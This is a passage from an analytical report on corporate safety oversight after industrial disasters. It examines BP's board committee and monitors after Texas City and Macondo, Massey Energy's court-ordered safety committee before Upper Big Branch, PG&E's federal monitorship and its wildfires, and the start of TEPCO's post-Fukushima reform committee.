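The SEEAC met and received its quarterly Orange Book, but the CSB argued that its members could not easily tell what the figures left out. On the day of the blowout, none of BP's independent directors had a background in refinery operations and process safety, and none of those on the SEEAC had worked in offshore drilling. The committee therefore depended on BP's employees to point out gaps in the information they provided.

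The CSB listed measures that a drilling company could track, including how often oil or gas enters a well unexpectedly (a "kick"), how quickly crews respond, and how many safety barriers fail inspection. BP's annual report for 2009 had no such measures. Its safety measures were the injury rate, which had fallen from 0.43 to 0.34 in a year, oil spills, and greenhouse gas emissions. Four years after Texas City, Hayward's letter to shareholders again put the falling injury rate near the top. Managers' own targets in the drilling business gave more weight to speed and completed wells than to safety, and the safety targets mostly covered personal safety.

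The U.S. Chemical Safety Board said it was a "legitimate question" whether a director who knew drilling would have noticed, but it did not claim to know the answer. An experienced driller would probably have asked for the number of kicks. That might not have changed how BP drilled one particular well, because boards do not review individual wells.

Like BP, Transocean had a board safety committee, but a much weaker one. Its health, safety and environment committee met once in 2010, the year the company lost the Deepwater Horizon rig and 11 people died on it, while its audit committee met 17 times. Transocean then paid its executives bonuses for the "best year" in its safety history, because the bonus formula relied mainly on injuries and dropped objects. The chief executive apologised after a public outcry.

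### The refinery expert BP was slow to appoint

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) had foreseen the problem of expertise. In March 2007 it asked BP to appoint a non-executive director with professional experience of refinery operations and process safety, and to put that person on the safety committee. BP instead hired Wilson to advise the board, created the Orange Book, gave the SEEAC a larger role and set up a committee of senior executives on operational risk. In the autumn of 2009, *CSB Statement Following OSHA BP Citations* noted that BP had still not adopted the recommendation, and BP had not done so by the time of the blowout.

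On May 25, 2016, more than nine years after making the request, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) closed it as an "Acceptable Alternative Action". According to the CSB's *Recommendations Status Change Summary*, BP had by then added several directors whose backgrounds were relevant to overseeing process safety. The SEEAC regularly reviewed leading and lagging indicators and took advice from an independent expert on refineries. Five weeks earlier, the CSB had published its criticism of the same board's lack of expertise at the time of the blowout. The two documents are consistent, because the criticism is about the board in 2010 and the summary is about the board in 2016, but together they show how long the change took. BP had sold the Texas City refinery in 2013.

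As an adviser, Wilson could explain a figure to the SEEAC, but unlike a director, he could not vote on the budget or on the chief executive's pay. But he had an advantage over any single director, because he could spend his time at the refineries. The CSB's request would have allowed BP to have both an adviser and a director.

The CSB has since closed all 12 of the Texas City recommendations it made to BP. The closures are useful evidence that BP took the measures it described, but weak evidence about how well those measures worked, since the CSB closed the request for a director after reviewing measures that BP itself submitted.

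Parts of the CSB's post-Macondo guidance for offshore boards read like a list of what the SEEAC had lacked. The CSB calls for a director who understands process safety, monthly briefings on the subject, news of incidents as they happen, regular site visits by directors and a full review each quarter. It also asks companies to publish leading indicators so that shareholders can judge the board. The CSB found that BP's reports to shareholders became much fuller from 2011, although BP's 2010 report still offered little data on process safety.

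### The court's monitors and the EPA's auditor

The government backed the second round of oversight. In November 2012 BP agreed to plead guilty to 11 counts of manslaughter, two environmental offences and obstructing Congress. A federal court accepted the plea in January 2013 and put the subsidiary responsible for the well on probation for five years. According to MarineLink's *Deepwater Horizon*, BP had to accept a process safety monitor and an ethics monitor, each for four years, and a separate auditor to report annually on its compliance.

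The process safety monitor's job was to review BP's risk management in deepwater drilling in the Gulf of Mexico and recommend improvements. Once again, the mandate was limited to the type of operation where the last accident had happened. It excluded refineries, including those that Wilson had covered.

The strongest pressure came from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which does not regulate drilling safety. On November 28, 2012, it suspended BP and many of its subsidiaries from new federal contracts. BP sued in August 2013 to overturn the ban. The two sides settled in March 2014, and BP could again compete for federal contracts and leases, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *EPA lifts post-Macondo contract suspension in agreement with BP*. In return, BP accepted five years of conditions, which also covered its convictions over Texas City and the Alaskan pipelines.

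EPA's *Administrative Agreement* gave the court's monitors a sanction Wilson had never had. BP had to adopt the process safety monitor's recommendations, after a set procedure for discussing them, and provide the money and staff to carry them out. Failing to do either would be a material breach of the agreement. A finding by the offshore regulator that BP was operating unacceptably could also count as a breach. BP's drilling subsidiary had to report leaks, injuries and overdue safety corrections to its own board and to that regulator. BP also had to keep senior US executives' pay tied to safety.

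The agreement also bound the parent company's directors. They had to keep the SEEAC, or a replacement, for as long as the agreement lasted. Each year they would receive a report on BP's compliance, and the company had to record any decisions or instructions the directors issued in response. A record like that is close to what an outsider would need to judge whether a board committee is functioning.

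The EPA's independent auditor, who was to check all this, had a much weaker position. BP paid the auditor and chose from candidates whom the EPA had found acceptable. Under the agreement, the auditor was expected to complete the yearly review from BP's own reports and certificates, the monitors' reports, and interviews with the monitors. The auditor could see BP's underlying records only if those sources were not enough. Further questions about the board went to BP's representative, who would answer with more documents. So the auditor could confirm that the SEEAC existed and had received its reports, but had no easy way to find out whether its members had understood them or argued about them. The EPA itself kept broader powers. It could examine BP's records and interview employees at work without a company representative present, though an employee could refuse.

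### What the monitors reported

The monitors took a long time to begin reporting. The process safety monitor's report is dated July 22, 2015, more than five years after the blowout. BP (2016) itself reported that in 2015 neither monitor found any violation of the court's terms and the court's auditor found no failure to comply.

The ethics monitor recommended changes to the role of senior managers and the board, and to how BP tracked internal investigations. He also recommended making managers in the Gulf responsible for ethics instead of leaving it to head office. BP agreed a plan with him and began a single system for recording employees' concerns. Its chief ethics officer met the SEEAC or the board's audit committee every quarter to review the trends. These meetings gave directors a source of bad news besides the operations managers, although the officer was still a BP employee.

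BP had finished its work under the EPA agreement by early 2019. Internal notes from BP America, which Democrats on a congressional committee later published, record more than 3,250 completed "milestones". The auditor, the accounting firm Grant Thornton, made four observations in its last report and found no deficiencies. The agreement expired on March 14. According to the notes, BP America expected the ethics monitor's last report to be "positive in tone".

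The notes are good evidence that BP did what it had promised. But milestones are usually actions, such as issuing a policy or delivering a report, and a company can complete thousands of them without anyone learning whether its wells are safer. The Gulf subsidiary had finished its probation without another blowout, but blowouts are rare, so such a short period without one is little evidence that the risk had fallen.

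BP America's *2019 Annual Operating Plan* (2019) lists a failure to sustain the ethics and compliance improvements "beyond the term of the Monitor" as a significant business risk. To guard against it, the company set up a new ethics and compliance committee, which first met in February 2019 with the outgoing monitor present. Each member agreed to lead a discussion with their staff on the value of courage. The committee took over the monitor's work but lacked his independence, because its members were senior BP people and nobody outside the company had to approve what they did.

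### After the monitors left

Some parts of the reforms outlasted the people appointed to monitor them. Twelve years after Wilson's appointment, the 2019 plan still took its process safety figures from the Orange Book. It tracked the rate of significant leaks and other process safety incidents at all of BP's US businesses, alongside the injury rate, and recorded a marked improvement between the first and second quarters. The SEEAC, whose successor is the safety and sustainability committee, has lasted through several changes of chairman and chief executive. In form, BP's reform has lasted about 20 years.

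Even after the reforms, a fire in September 2022 killed two brothers working at the refinery that BP ran near Toledo, Ohio. Liquid naphtha, a flammable petroleum product, had overflowed into a drum meant for fuel gas. The two men drained it onto the ground, and the vapour ignited. At Texas City, too, operators had lost track of the level of a flammable liquid until it overflowed into equipment that could not contain it safely.

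Toledo was one of the five refineries that Wilson had monitored, so the fire was the kind of accident the Baker Panel's reforms were meant to prevent. Wilson's minimum term had ended ten years before. The court's process safety monitor had dealt only with drilling, and the EPA agreement had ended three and a half years earlier. The fire shows that BP had not permanently learned the lesson that had cost it the most, though it does not prove that the company's safety committee had become a formality.

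In BP's defence, it had no accident on the scale of Texas City or Macondo between 2010 and 2022, after having two in five years. Bob Dudley, who became chief executive after the blowout, ordered a review of pay so that it would reward safe behaviour, and later said that it sometimes takes "a near death experience to radically change a company". Critics reply that BP said much the same after Texas City. Its sustainability report for 2005 described a fundamental review of its safety systems and new investment in its plants, but four years later OSHA found that pipe checks were overdue.

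The cost of the blowout may explain more of the later improvement than the monitors do. BP's shares lost over 48 percent of their value in about two months, and it agreed to pay $18.7 billion in a single settlement with the US government. OSHA's record penalty was less than a third of one percent of that. BP also sold oil fields and refineries, including Texas City, and a company with fewer hazardous sites should expect fewer accidents. Nobody can separate these effects from the work of the SEEAC, whose discussions remain private.

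## Massey Energy's court-ordered safety committee

Massey Energy, a Virginia-based coal company, carried out far less of its promised reform than BP did. In June 2008, two years after a fatal mine fire, a West Virginia court ordered it to set up a board safety committee. Less than two years after the order, an explosion killed 29 of the company's miners. The committee existed by then but had apparently not begun to collect the information it needed.

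### The Aracoma fire

Massey was the largest coal producer in Central Appalachia. Don Blankenship became its chief executive in 2000 and also chaired its board. In October 2005 he sent the superintendents of its underground mines a memo telling them to ignore any request to do anything except "run coal". One of his examples was building overcasts, the enclosed crossings that keep air streams separate in a mine's ventilation system. A week later he wrote that he had not meant safety to come second.

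On January 19, 2006, a fire at Massey's Aracoma mine in West Virginia killed two miners, Don Bragg and Ellery Hatfield. The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), the federal agency that inspects mines, imposed a $1.5 million fine, its highest until then for a fatal coal mining accident. The company later pleaded guilty to ten criminal charges, including a wilful safety violation that resulted in death. Much of what outsiders know about Massey's board comes from Strine (2011), the Delaware opinion in *In re Massey Energy Company Derivative and Class Action Litigation*, which he wrote eight years before the ice cream case. The opinion cites reports that one of Blankenship's own troubleshooters told Blankenship about the dangerous conditions as little as six days before the fire.

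A shareholder had already tried to reform the board through a derivative suit about labour and environmental violations. In the *Stipulation of Settlement* (2005), Massey agreed to governance changes that did not deal with safety. It would make its by-laws easier to amend, allow for a larger board and lower the directors' retirement age from 78 to 74, except for those already serving. The shareholder's lawyers received $2.5 million.

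### What the 2008 order required

The next suit came in July 2007 from the Manville Personal Injury Settlement Trust, a Massey shareholder that compensates people harmed by asbestos. It accused Blankenship and the other directors of failing to make the company obey safety and environmental laws. The two sides settled in May 2008, and a state judge, Irene Berger, approved the terms in June. The trust gave up its claims about past conduct in exchange for reforms that were to last five years.

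The central reform was a Safety and Environmental Committee of the board, which had to report to the full board every quarter on whether Massey was complying with mine safety law. The company also had to appoint separate vice presidents for safety and environmental practices and publish an annual social responsibility report for shareholders, according to Motley Rice (2008), the trust's lawyers. The safety vice president was to report to the committee. *Manville Personal Injury Settlement Fund v. Don L. Blankenship* (Ketchum, 2013) quotes the trust as saying that information would travel "from the mines to the Board, and ultimately to the shareholders".

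The vice president's reporting line was probably the most valuable part. A safety executive who reports to the chief executive usually depends on that person for pay, budget and promotion, and the chief executive can see bad news first and decide what the directors hear. Reporting to a committee of directors instead lets the safety executive tell them when the chief executive is causing a safety problem.

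Unlike BP's board, Massey's had relevant expertise. In *Mercier et al v. Blankenship et al*, a federal ruling on another shareholder's suit, Faber (2009) listed the safety committee's members as given in the complaint. James Crawford had run another coal company. Stanley Suboleski had been Massey's interim chief operating officer and later a member of the federal commission that hears mine safety disputes. His years at Massey, however, made him less independent than an outsider.

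### What Massey did

Massey created the committee and hired a safety vice president, but the vice president reported to Blankenship. According to an NPR report published by the radio station WYSO, the directors learned only after the 2010 explosion that he had set up a safety reporting system that defied the court's order. The committee could still have asked for the company's compliance data itself, but it began gathering information from the compliance reporting system only after the explosion.

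The trust later complained that one edition of the annual report lacked the section on worker safety compliance that the settlement required, according to the West Virginia Record's *Supreme Court rules against Massey shareholders in contempt proceeding*. When Massey Energy announced its first social responsibility report, the highlights included community programmes and the planting of more than a million trees.

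WYSO also listed mines with well-known problems that the board had not acted on. One had an injury rate more than double the national average, and another had hundreds of safety violations and millions of dollars in fines. Even without compliance data of its own, the committee could have started with these mines.

The evidence for these failures is good, but no court has ruled on whether the directors broke the order. The evidence comes from an account by Ken Ward, a reporter at the *Charleston Gazette*, of more than 5,300 pages that a judge unsealed in shareholders' litigation. Strine wrote that the board "took action to comply" with the settlement. That can be consistent with Ward's account, because forming a committee and filling a new post are actions, even if the appointee reports to the wrong person.

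Massey's committee seems never to have worked, rather than starting well and becoming a formality. Someone who checked only its formal features in 2009 would have found a charter, qualified members and a new vice president.

### Upper Big Branch

On April 5, 2010, an explosion at Massey's Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. It was the deadliest American mining accident in 40 years. The McAteer report, commissioned by West Virginia's governor, concluded that three basic protections had failed. Ventilation should have carried away methane, a flammable gas that seeps out of coal. Water sprays on the mining equipment should have put out small ignitions. Crushed limestone, called rock dust, should have covered the mine's surfaces so that a small fire could not ignite the coal dust and spread.

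These problems were not new. State and federal inspectors had cited the mine every month in 2009 for violating its ventilation plan. One two-man crew, working part-time with faulty equipment, spread rock dust for the entire mine. After the explosion, MSHA tested 1,803 dust samples and found that about 79 percent violated federal rules. Miners who raised the poor ventilation with senior managers were told not to worry about it.

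Massey's managers pointed to other safety measures, such as making miners wear reflective clothing. Like BP, Massey made progress on personal safety. The McAteer report credited some of these measures but found the company "woefully short" on ventilation and rock dust.

### The directors' defence

MSHA citations for safety violations at Massey's mines rose every year from 2005 to 2009. In 2009 the agency issued 10,653 citations and orders, a record for the company. A board that received quarterly compliance reports should have found this alarming.

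The directors told the Delaware court that they had taken several steps after the settlement, including a "Hazard Elimination Program" to find and fix problem areas. They argued that citations had risen because MSHA was enforcing the rules more strictly across the industry. Measured by violations per day of inspection, Massey was slightly worse than the industry average in 2008 and slightly better in 2009.

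The objection to using the raw count is reasonable, since more inspections will produce more citations even if a company's mines stay the same. But a company-wide average can hide one very dangerous mine. In 2009 MSHA issued 48 orders withdrawing miners from parts of Upper Big Branch for repeated serious violations that the company knew or should have known about. That was nearly 19 times the national rate. Directors who asked for the figures mine by mine would have had good reason to question Blankenship about Upper Big Branch.

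Strine also criticised the defence because Blankenship made large and small decisions about safety compliance at individual mines, yet the board "did not direct any of its motion at him" or at other top managers. A programme to eliminate hazards could do little about a chief executive who thought regulators knew less about safety than he did. At a Labor Day event in 2009, Blankenship said it was "silly" to think that politicians cared more about miners' safety than Massey did. Bobby Inman, the lead independent director, agreed with him that MSHA favoured unions and was targeting Massey's non-union mines.

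The independent directors held a majority and could have replaced Blankenship. After the explosion they at first supported him, but in August 2010 the board appointed two new directors to review the company's management and practices. By November the two were recommending that he leave. Their review called for a new "tone at the top", according to WEKU's *Internal Review Scorned Massey Image and CEO* (2011), although it also reported nothing "inadequate or deficient" in Massey's safety programmes. When the independent directors told Blankenship to stop attacking MSHA in public, he objected, and Inman suggested that he consider retiring. He left on December 3 with about $12 million in severance.

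The reviewers had also been asked whether the board had failed to improve safety after Aracoma, but they needed at least three more months to finish. They suggested a panel of safety experts, but the board set the idea aside because it was trying to sell the company and thought a panel might deter buyers.

### How much the Delaware court established

Strine's opinion is the best single account of Massey's board, but he wrote it without a trial. In January 2011 the board agreed to sell Massey to a rival, Alpha Natural Resources. Shareholders asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop the merger until a court could hear the full case. They argued that the directors had failed to get any value for the shareholders' legal claims against them. Strine therefore had to predict which facts a trial would probably establish, and he ruled five days after the parties submitted their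 final arguments.

The judge refused the injunction, but he thought the claim that directors had knowingly neglected their duty of oversight was strong enough to survive a motion to dismiss. The shareholders' evidence supported a "plausible inference" that the independent directors had made only a show of oversight. He added that a trial might well clear them.

Some of the facts Strine relied on are solid, including the guilty pleas, the deaths and the number of citations. A citation, however, is only an inspector's allegation until the company accepts it or loses its appeal, and in 2009 Massey contested 34 percent of its alleged violations, compared with 27 percent across the industry. The directors' motives are much less certain, because Strine inferred them from depositions, minutes and documents that no one had yet tested at trial.

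### Why nobody enforced the order in time

Berger's court kept the power to enforce the settlement, but only the parties, meaning the trust and the people it had sued, could bring a complaint. The trust could act only on Massey's behalf, and the settlement expressly gave no rights to third parties. Miners, who had the most to lose if the committee failed, could not use the order to demand that Massey obey it.

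Vernon Mercier, a shareholder who had objected to the settlement, told a federal court in December 2008 that the directors were already breaking it. The directors replied that they were complying and that the alleged breaches were not material. Judge Faber was reluctant to decide a question that the state court had reserved for itself, and he dismissed the suit in September 2009, partly because the settlement had released most of the older claims. The directors also asked him to penalise Mercier and his lawyers for bringing the case, according to Cravath's *Shareholder Derivative Action Against Massey Energy Dismissed* (2009), a notice by the directors' law firm. When Faber dismissed the suit, six months before the explosion, no court had examined whether the committee was doing its job.

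On April 16, 2010, 11 days after the explosion, the trust asked the state court to hold the directors in contempt for disobeying its order. The trust could probably have cited the missing section of the annual report as evidence earlier, but it had no easy way to know whom the safety vice president reported to or whether the committee was collecting data. The rulings on the settlement describe no independent monitor or anyone with the power to inspect records and question employees, as the EPA had at BP.

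The state court ordered the directors to respond within a week of the trust's petition, but it had not ruled when the merger took effect on June 1, 2011. The trust and two other investors had asked West Virginia's highest court to stop the sale, and it had refused the day before, as Strine had in Delaware. More than 99 percent of the Massey shares voted were in favour of the merger. Alpha then owned all of Massey, so the former shareholders could no longer sue on its behalf. Massey's new sole director concluded that the reforms conflicted with a charter amendment that put the company's safety operations under Alpha's programmes. The reforms stopped applying about two years early.

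The trial judge dismissed the contempt petitions that September without deciding whether the directors had disobeyed the order, and a majority of the state's highest court, including Ketchum, upheld the dismissal in 2013. Davis (2013), dissenting in *Manville Personal Injury Settlement Trust v. Don L. Blankenship*, argued that the court should have paused the merger until the trial judge had ruled on contempt, and called the resulting harm irreversible. Davis treated the directors' disobedience as established, which it was not, but was right that the merger had removed the last chance to settle the question in that case.

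Punishment for other misconduct came later. A former superintendent at Upper Big Branch received 21 months in prison for conspiring to impede federal inspectors, and the former president of another Massey subsidiary received 42 months for conspiring to hide safety violations, according to the law firm Robbins Geller. In 2014 a federal court approved a $265 million settlement between Alpha and shareholders who said Massey had misled them about safety. No one had put nearly that much money at stake over the safety committee while Upper Big Branch was still operating.

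## PG&E under a court-appointed monitor

Massey's court order came without a monitor, but Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), which supplies power to about 16 million people in northern and central California, had one for most of its five-year probation. A federal judge could also tighten the probation terms. PG&E's gas business became safer in those years, but its power lines started some of the worst wildfires in the state's history.

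### San Bruno and the sentence

On September 9, 2010, a 30-inch PG&E gas pipeline ruptured and exploded in San Bruno, near San Francisco. The fire burned for hours while employees tried to shut off the gas. The disaster killed eight people and injured 58 more. In 2016 a federal jury convicted the company of six felonies, including failing to keep proper pipeline records and obstructing the official accident investigation.

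PG&E's probation ran from January 2017 to January 2022. Mark Filip, of the law firm Kirkland & Ellis, led the monitor's team, and Judge William Alsup supervised the case. Filip's team described its work in a final report, which Alsup attached to *Request for Critiques* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2021). The team's original mandate, which did not mention wildfires, covered 15 technical requirements for the gas system, the company's compliance and ethics programme, and its general efforts to become safer.

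### What changed in the gas business

Bad records had been central to the San Bruno explosion, so several of the 15 requirements made PG&E find out what pipe it had in the ground and how much pressure that pipe could take. Others set mileage targets. PG&E had to strength-test at least 500 miles of pipeline in two years and tested 540. It had to modify about 300 miles so that inspection devices could travel inside the pipe, and modified 397. It also had to stop regularly raising the pressure in pipelines to their supposed maximum, a practice that had let it avoid assessing them for manufacturing defects.

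Filip's team checked this itself by attending strength tests, auditing pressure data and calculating how long 11 sections of pipe would last. It concluded that the improvement in gas operations was "sustained and substantial".

No gas pipeline explosion injured a PG&E customer between San Bruno and the monitor's report, but such explosions are rare, so the company's handling of smaller problems is more informative. In 2020, gas pressure exceeded the legal limit by more than 10 percent in nine incidents. The monitor's team complained to senior gas managers that new training was not due until the following spring. The managers moved the training up, and there were fewer such incidents in 2021. PG&E was slower to correct its handling of gas leak reports. In 2018 it had to recheck about 47,600 reports that staff had cancelled, some perhaps without proof that the leak had stopped. It planned a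 special desk to review cancellations but had not set it up by the next summer, and it had to recheck another 8,000 reports.

The monitor does not deserve all the credit, because PG&E had begun some of this work years before the trial. In 2013, federal accident investigators accepted its search for pipeline records as satisfactory. And in 2021, many long-serving employees still doubted that managers wanted to hear bad news.

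### Two fire disasters outside the mandate

In October 2017, nine months into the probation, strong winds blew trees and branches onto PG&E's lines and started a series of fires north of San Francisco that killed 22 people. In November 2018, a worn hook on a transmission tower broke and started the Camp Fire, which destroyed the town of Paradise and killed 84 people. PG&E later pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter.

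Filip's team worked inside the company throughout, but its mandate initially covered only gas and ethics. Like the refinery-only mandate at BP, it was shaped by the previous disaster. The court extended it to wildfires in late 2018 and early 2019.

The new terms were much tougher than anything BP or Massey had faced. In April 2019 Alsup ordered PG&E to obey the state's tree-clearance laws in full and meet the targets in its state-approved wildfire plan. The company could not pay dividends until its tree work complied. The monitor was to make regular, unannounced inspections of lines and equipment and to question employees and contractors in the field.

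These inspections soon found problems that had not shown up in the paperwork. In the summer of 2019, more than half of the line segments Filip's team checked did not meet PG&E's own standard for enhanced tree work. CapRadio reported that contractors had missed hazardous trees in more than 400 cases, and that one had falsely certified work on a dangerous tree as complete. PG&E rewrote its instructions and retrained its crews. That autumn, 98.6 percent of the trees the monitor checked on these lines met the standard, and by 2021 the figure was 99.5 percent. But PG&E had so many trees near its lines that, by the team's estimate, crews still missed about 60,000 across the high-risk areas in 2021.

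### Meeting the targets without reducing the risk

The state set targets in miles of line, and PG&E largely met them. But in 2020 only 6.3 percent of its enhanced tree work was on the riskiest tenth of its lines, as ranked by its own model. Choosing lines at random would have put about 10 percent there. Filip's team called this "formalistic compliance" and complained to Alsup in October 2020. By then the company had a new chief risk officer, who set up a committee of managers to review each project. In 2021 the share of work on the riskiest tenth rose to 83 percent.

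PG&E's programme to strengthen its lines had a similar flaw. From mid-2019, the company counted lines it was rebuilding after wildfires, including the Camp Fire, towards its annual target. Without them, it would have missed the target in both 2019 and 2020.

This was a different kind of failure from Massey's. PG&E did the work and reported it, and the state had approved the targets, including a cut in the yearly goal for enhanced tree work from 2,450 miles to 1,800. A director or regulator who saw only the mileage would have had no reason to worry. The monitor noticed the problem because his mandate let him ask whether the work made fires less likely. Even so, it took nearly two fire seasons to change where the crews worked.

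Repairs were a bigger problem. By June 2021 PG&E had more than 516,000 unfinished repair orders on its power lines, and the estimated cost of clearing the backlog was over $3 billion. One order was for a rotten wooden crossarm that an inspector had reported in August 2019. The repair was due by February 2020, but in June 2021 the crossarm broke and started a small fire.

### A new board and a court-ordered committee

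In May 2019 Alsup ordered PG&E's directors to visit Paradise and San Bruno with the chief executive and meet victims. He also made a board committee responsible for tracking the wildfire plan and the new terms of probation. The committee had to report to the full board at least once a quarter, in writing and in person, and explain how PG&E would make up any shortfall. Massey's committee also had to report to its board quarterly, but at PG&E an outsider was checking the same work in the field.

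PG&E went into bankruptcy during the probation and, according to Claims Journal's *PG&E's Criminal Probation to End Amid Ongoing Safety Worries*, agreed to settlements of more than $25.5 billion before it emerged. By November 2021 every non-executive director on its board had joined in 2019 or later, most in mid-2020. The new directors included a former president of San Diego Gas & Electric, a former head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency, and a lawyer who had been a monitor at another utility.

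This was far more relevant experience than BP's safety committee had in 2010, but PG&E's leadership changed constantly. During the monitorship the company had five chief executives, five heads of safety and at least 45 different directors. Filip's team thought each group of leaders had brought its own priorities, and that employees who had worked there for 20 or 30 years had become disillusioned. In its final report, the team did not assess the committee that Alsup ordered. It credited the chief risk officer and the managers' committee, whose meetings the monitor's staff attended, with improving how PG&E chose which tree work to do.

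### The judge's verdict and PG&E's reply

Alsup assessed the probation six days before it ended, in *Final Comments of District Court upon Expiration of PG&E's Probation* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2022). "We have tried hard to rehabilitate PG&E," he wrote, but "I must acknowledge failure". He counted at least 31 wildfires, nearly 1.5 million acres burned and 113 deaths, and called the company "a continuing menace to California". His death toll is probably slightly too high, because the monitor's list of 113 wildfire victims includes two from a 2015 fire, before the probation. KQED's *PG&E Exits Federal Probation Despite What Judge Calls Five-Year 'Crime Spree'* reported 111 deaths.

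Alsup blamed two long-standing habits at PG&E. The company used outside contractors for nearly all its tree work, then blamed them when a tree they had missed started a fire. It also preferred to keep the power on. After the 2017 fires, Alsup proposed that PG&E switch off lines with known hazard trees before a windstorm. PG&E objected and he did not order it, but the company later began such shutoffs itself. In 2019, despite severe windstorms, none of the local distribution lines that carry its power to customers started a fire. Customers complained about the outages, and PG&E relaxed its criteria for shutoffs. In 2020, a tree fell on a live line in a windstorm and started the Zogg Fire, which killed four people.

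The Dixie Fire of July 2021 was his other example. A dam and a road tunnel lost power early one morning, and PG&E took more than nine hours to find the cause. It left the line on all day, although the only other customer was a railway whose signals had batteries. A tree that had fallen against the live wire slowly heated up and caught fire, and the blaze burned more than 960,000 acres.

PG&E's *Response to Request for a Final Report* (2021) describes the grid as "fundamentally safer" than four years earlier. The company had spent about $12 billion on wildfire safety in five years and had raised its yearly spending on trees from about $440 million to $1.4 billion. It argued that its lines dated from a time when a spark was much less dangerous. In 2012 about 15 percent of its territory was in areas the state classed as high fire threat, and by 2021 more than half was. PG&E also calculated that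 its latest shutoff rules would have prevented 96 percent of the building losses from fires its equipment caused between 2012 and 2020. The company had revised the rules with those same fires in mind, which makes the result less impressive.

Alsup accepted that drought and global warming had made the fires worse, but he thought they were reasons to clear trees faster. In his view, PG&E had fallen behind over decades when the law already required it to do this work. He estimated that the company was still at least seven years from catching up.

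### How much to blame on the monitorship

The fires of 2017 and 2018 killed 106 of the 111 people who died during the probation, before Alsup issued his first wildfire order. The monitor's narrow mandate therefore explains the deaths better than anything Filip's team did. The court could have widened the mandate after October 2017 but waited more than a year. Widening it earlier still might not have saved Paradise, because the team began with trees when it turned to power lines and did not review transmission towers until 2020.

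Most of the burned area came later, while the monitor was in place, and the Dixie Fire alone accounts for almost two-thirds of Alsup's total. But the size of a fire depends heavily on wind and drought, so the number of fires is a fairer test of the company. The *PG&E Independent Safety Monitor Status Update Report* (2026), by PG&E's next monitor, Filsinger Energy Partners, gives the counts. In the high-threat areas, PG&E's equipment started 199 fires that spread more than a metre in 2017 and 132 in 2021. But 2017 was unusually bad, and the 2021 count was slightly higher than those for 2015 (129) and 2016 (122). Adjusted for dangerous weather, however, PG&E's rate did fall steadily from 2017 to 2022.

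The raw number dropped clearly only after 2021, to 87 in 2022 and 58 in 2025, probably because PG&E changed its equipment settings. On July 28, 2021, two weeks after the Dixie Fire began, PG&E started adjusting its equipment, on its own initiative, to cut power much faster when something touches a line. It planned to cover all its high-threat lines in 2022. Alsup agreed that the settings would have prevented the Dixie Fire and asked why PG&E had not used them before. The same question applies to the court and the monitor, who had focused much of their effort on tree work. The state regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), later reported that the fast settings reduced wildfire risk more efficiently than enhanced tree work did.

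The CPUC also gave PG&E mixed incentives. It fined the company $125 million over a 2019 wildfire and $106 million for violating CPUC guidelines during power shutoffs that autumn. The second penalty was justified, because PG&E had often failed to warn customers, some of whom depended on medical equipment. But a manager could reasonably conclude that turning the power off was almost as risky for the company as leaving it on.

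Five years was the legal maximum for PG&E's probation, and federal prosecutors declined to ask for more time. They also declined to seek a hearing on whether PG&E had violated its probation by starting two of the fires. Catherine Sandoval, a former CPUC commissioner, told KQED that this was disappointing. Alsup regretted requiring PG&E to hire only about 30 tree inspectors of its own.

### The state's Independent Safety Monitor

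PG&E went only two days without a monitor after Filip's term ended. In May 2020, when the CPUC approved the company's plan for leaving bankruptcy, it required shareholders to pay for a successor. The consulting firm Filsinger Energy Partners won the work through competitive bidding and signed its contract on January 27, 2022. As the Independent Safety Monitor, the firm is due to serve through 2027 and publishes a report about every six months.

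The new mandate covers both gas and electricity but is weaker in other ways. Filsinger Energy Partners' *PG&E Independent Safety Monitor Status Update Report* (2022) states that the monitor does not suggest solutions or rank dangers by priority. Filip did both, and reported to a judge who could issue orders based on his complaints. Filsinger's contract is with PG&E, and unless it says otherwise, it has not independently confirmed what the company tells it.

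But others can act on what the monitor publishes. Cal Advocates, which represents consumers in CPUC cases, cited the monitor's May 2025 report when it asked the regulator to make PG&E plan how to complete overdue power-line replacements.

The eighth report, from May 2026, records the best wildfire results since San Bruno. PG&E's equipment started fewer fires in high-threat areas in 2025 than in any year since at least 2014, and none of those fires grew beyond 100 acres. Fires started by its equipment had killed or injured nobody and destroyed no buildings in three years. Milder weather probably helped in 2025, and the weather-adjusted rate of fires has been roughly flat since 2022. In the gas business, employees' answers to a safety survey improved in every category, and fewer excavators hit PG&E's pipes.

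The report is less encouraging about maintenance. In 2023 and 2024 PG&E spent about twice the approved amount on emergency replacements at its substations, and about 35 percent less than approved on replacing switchgear, circuit breakers and batteries before they failed. It spent about $43,000 of the $6.9 million approved for batteries. Failing poles caused 2,903 outages in 2025, up from 823 in 2020, although they started far fewer fires. Filsinger is investigating why. PG&E also spent less than approved on gas transmission and storage. Filip had warned in 2021 that wildfire work might draw people and money away from gas.

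Leadership turnover, another of Filip's concerns, has continued. In January 2026 PG&E carried out its largest reorganisation of senior managers since Filsinger began, a few months after moving its chief risk officer to another post.

PG&E still leaves some known defects unrepaired for years. In June 2021 it recorded a badly installed clamp on a power line, with a repair deadline of June 2022. Staff rechecked the clamp in each of the next three years, found no change and did not repair it. In 2025 it failed and started a fire. Filsinger's inspectors also visited 400 structures with open repair orders, deliberately including many old orders, and asked PG&E to reassess 19. The company decided that five needed faster repair. All five had first been reported between 2019 and 2021, while Filip was still the monitor.

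## TEPCO's outside monitoring committee after Fukushima

PG&E's monitor sent inspectors into the field and reported to a federal judge. After the accident at its Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) chose much gentler oversight. In September 2012 it created the Nuclear Reform Monitoring Committee, a small group of prominent people who advised its board and relied heavily on TEPCO's self-assessments. The committee reported significant progress in 2017 and praised the company again in February 2020. Seven months later, an operator at TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant used a colleague's identity card to reach the control room. It then emerged that the plant had left broken intrusion detectors unrepaired, some for more than a month.

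### The committee's members and powers

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at three of Fukushima Daiichi's reactors, and about 160,000 people fled (Yamaguchi, 2026, *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws*). TEPCO later conceded that before the accident it had assumed nuclear safety was "fully established" and had prioritized business concerns such as how much of the time its reactors ran.

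The reform plan TEPCO announced in March 2013 was meant to raise safety awareness, rebuild technical skills and improve communication with the public. The company's president led the task force that carried it out. The committee monitored this work and advised the board, according to TEPCO's *Nuclear Reform*.

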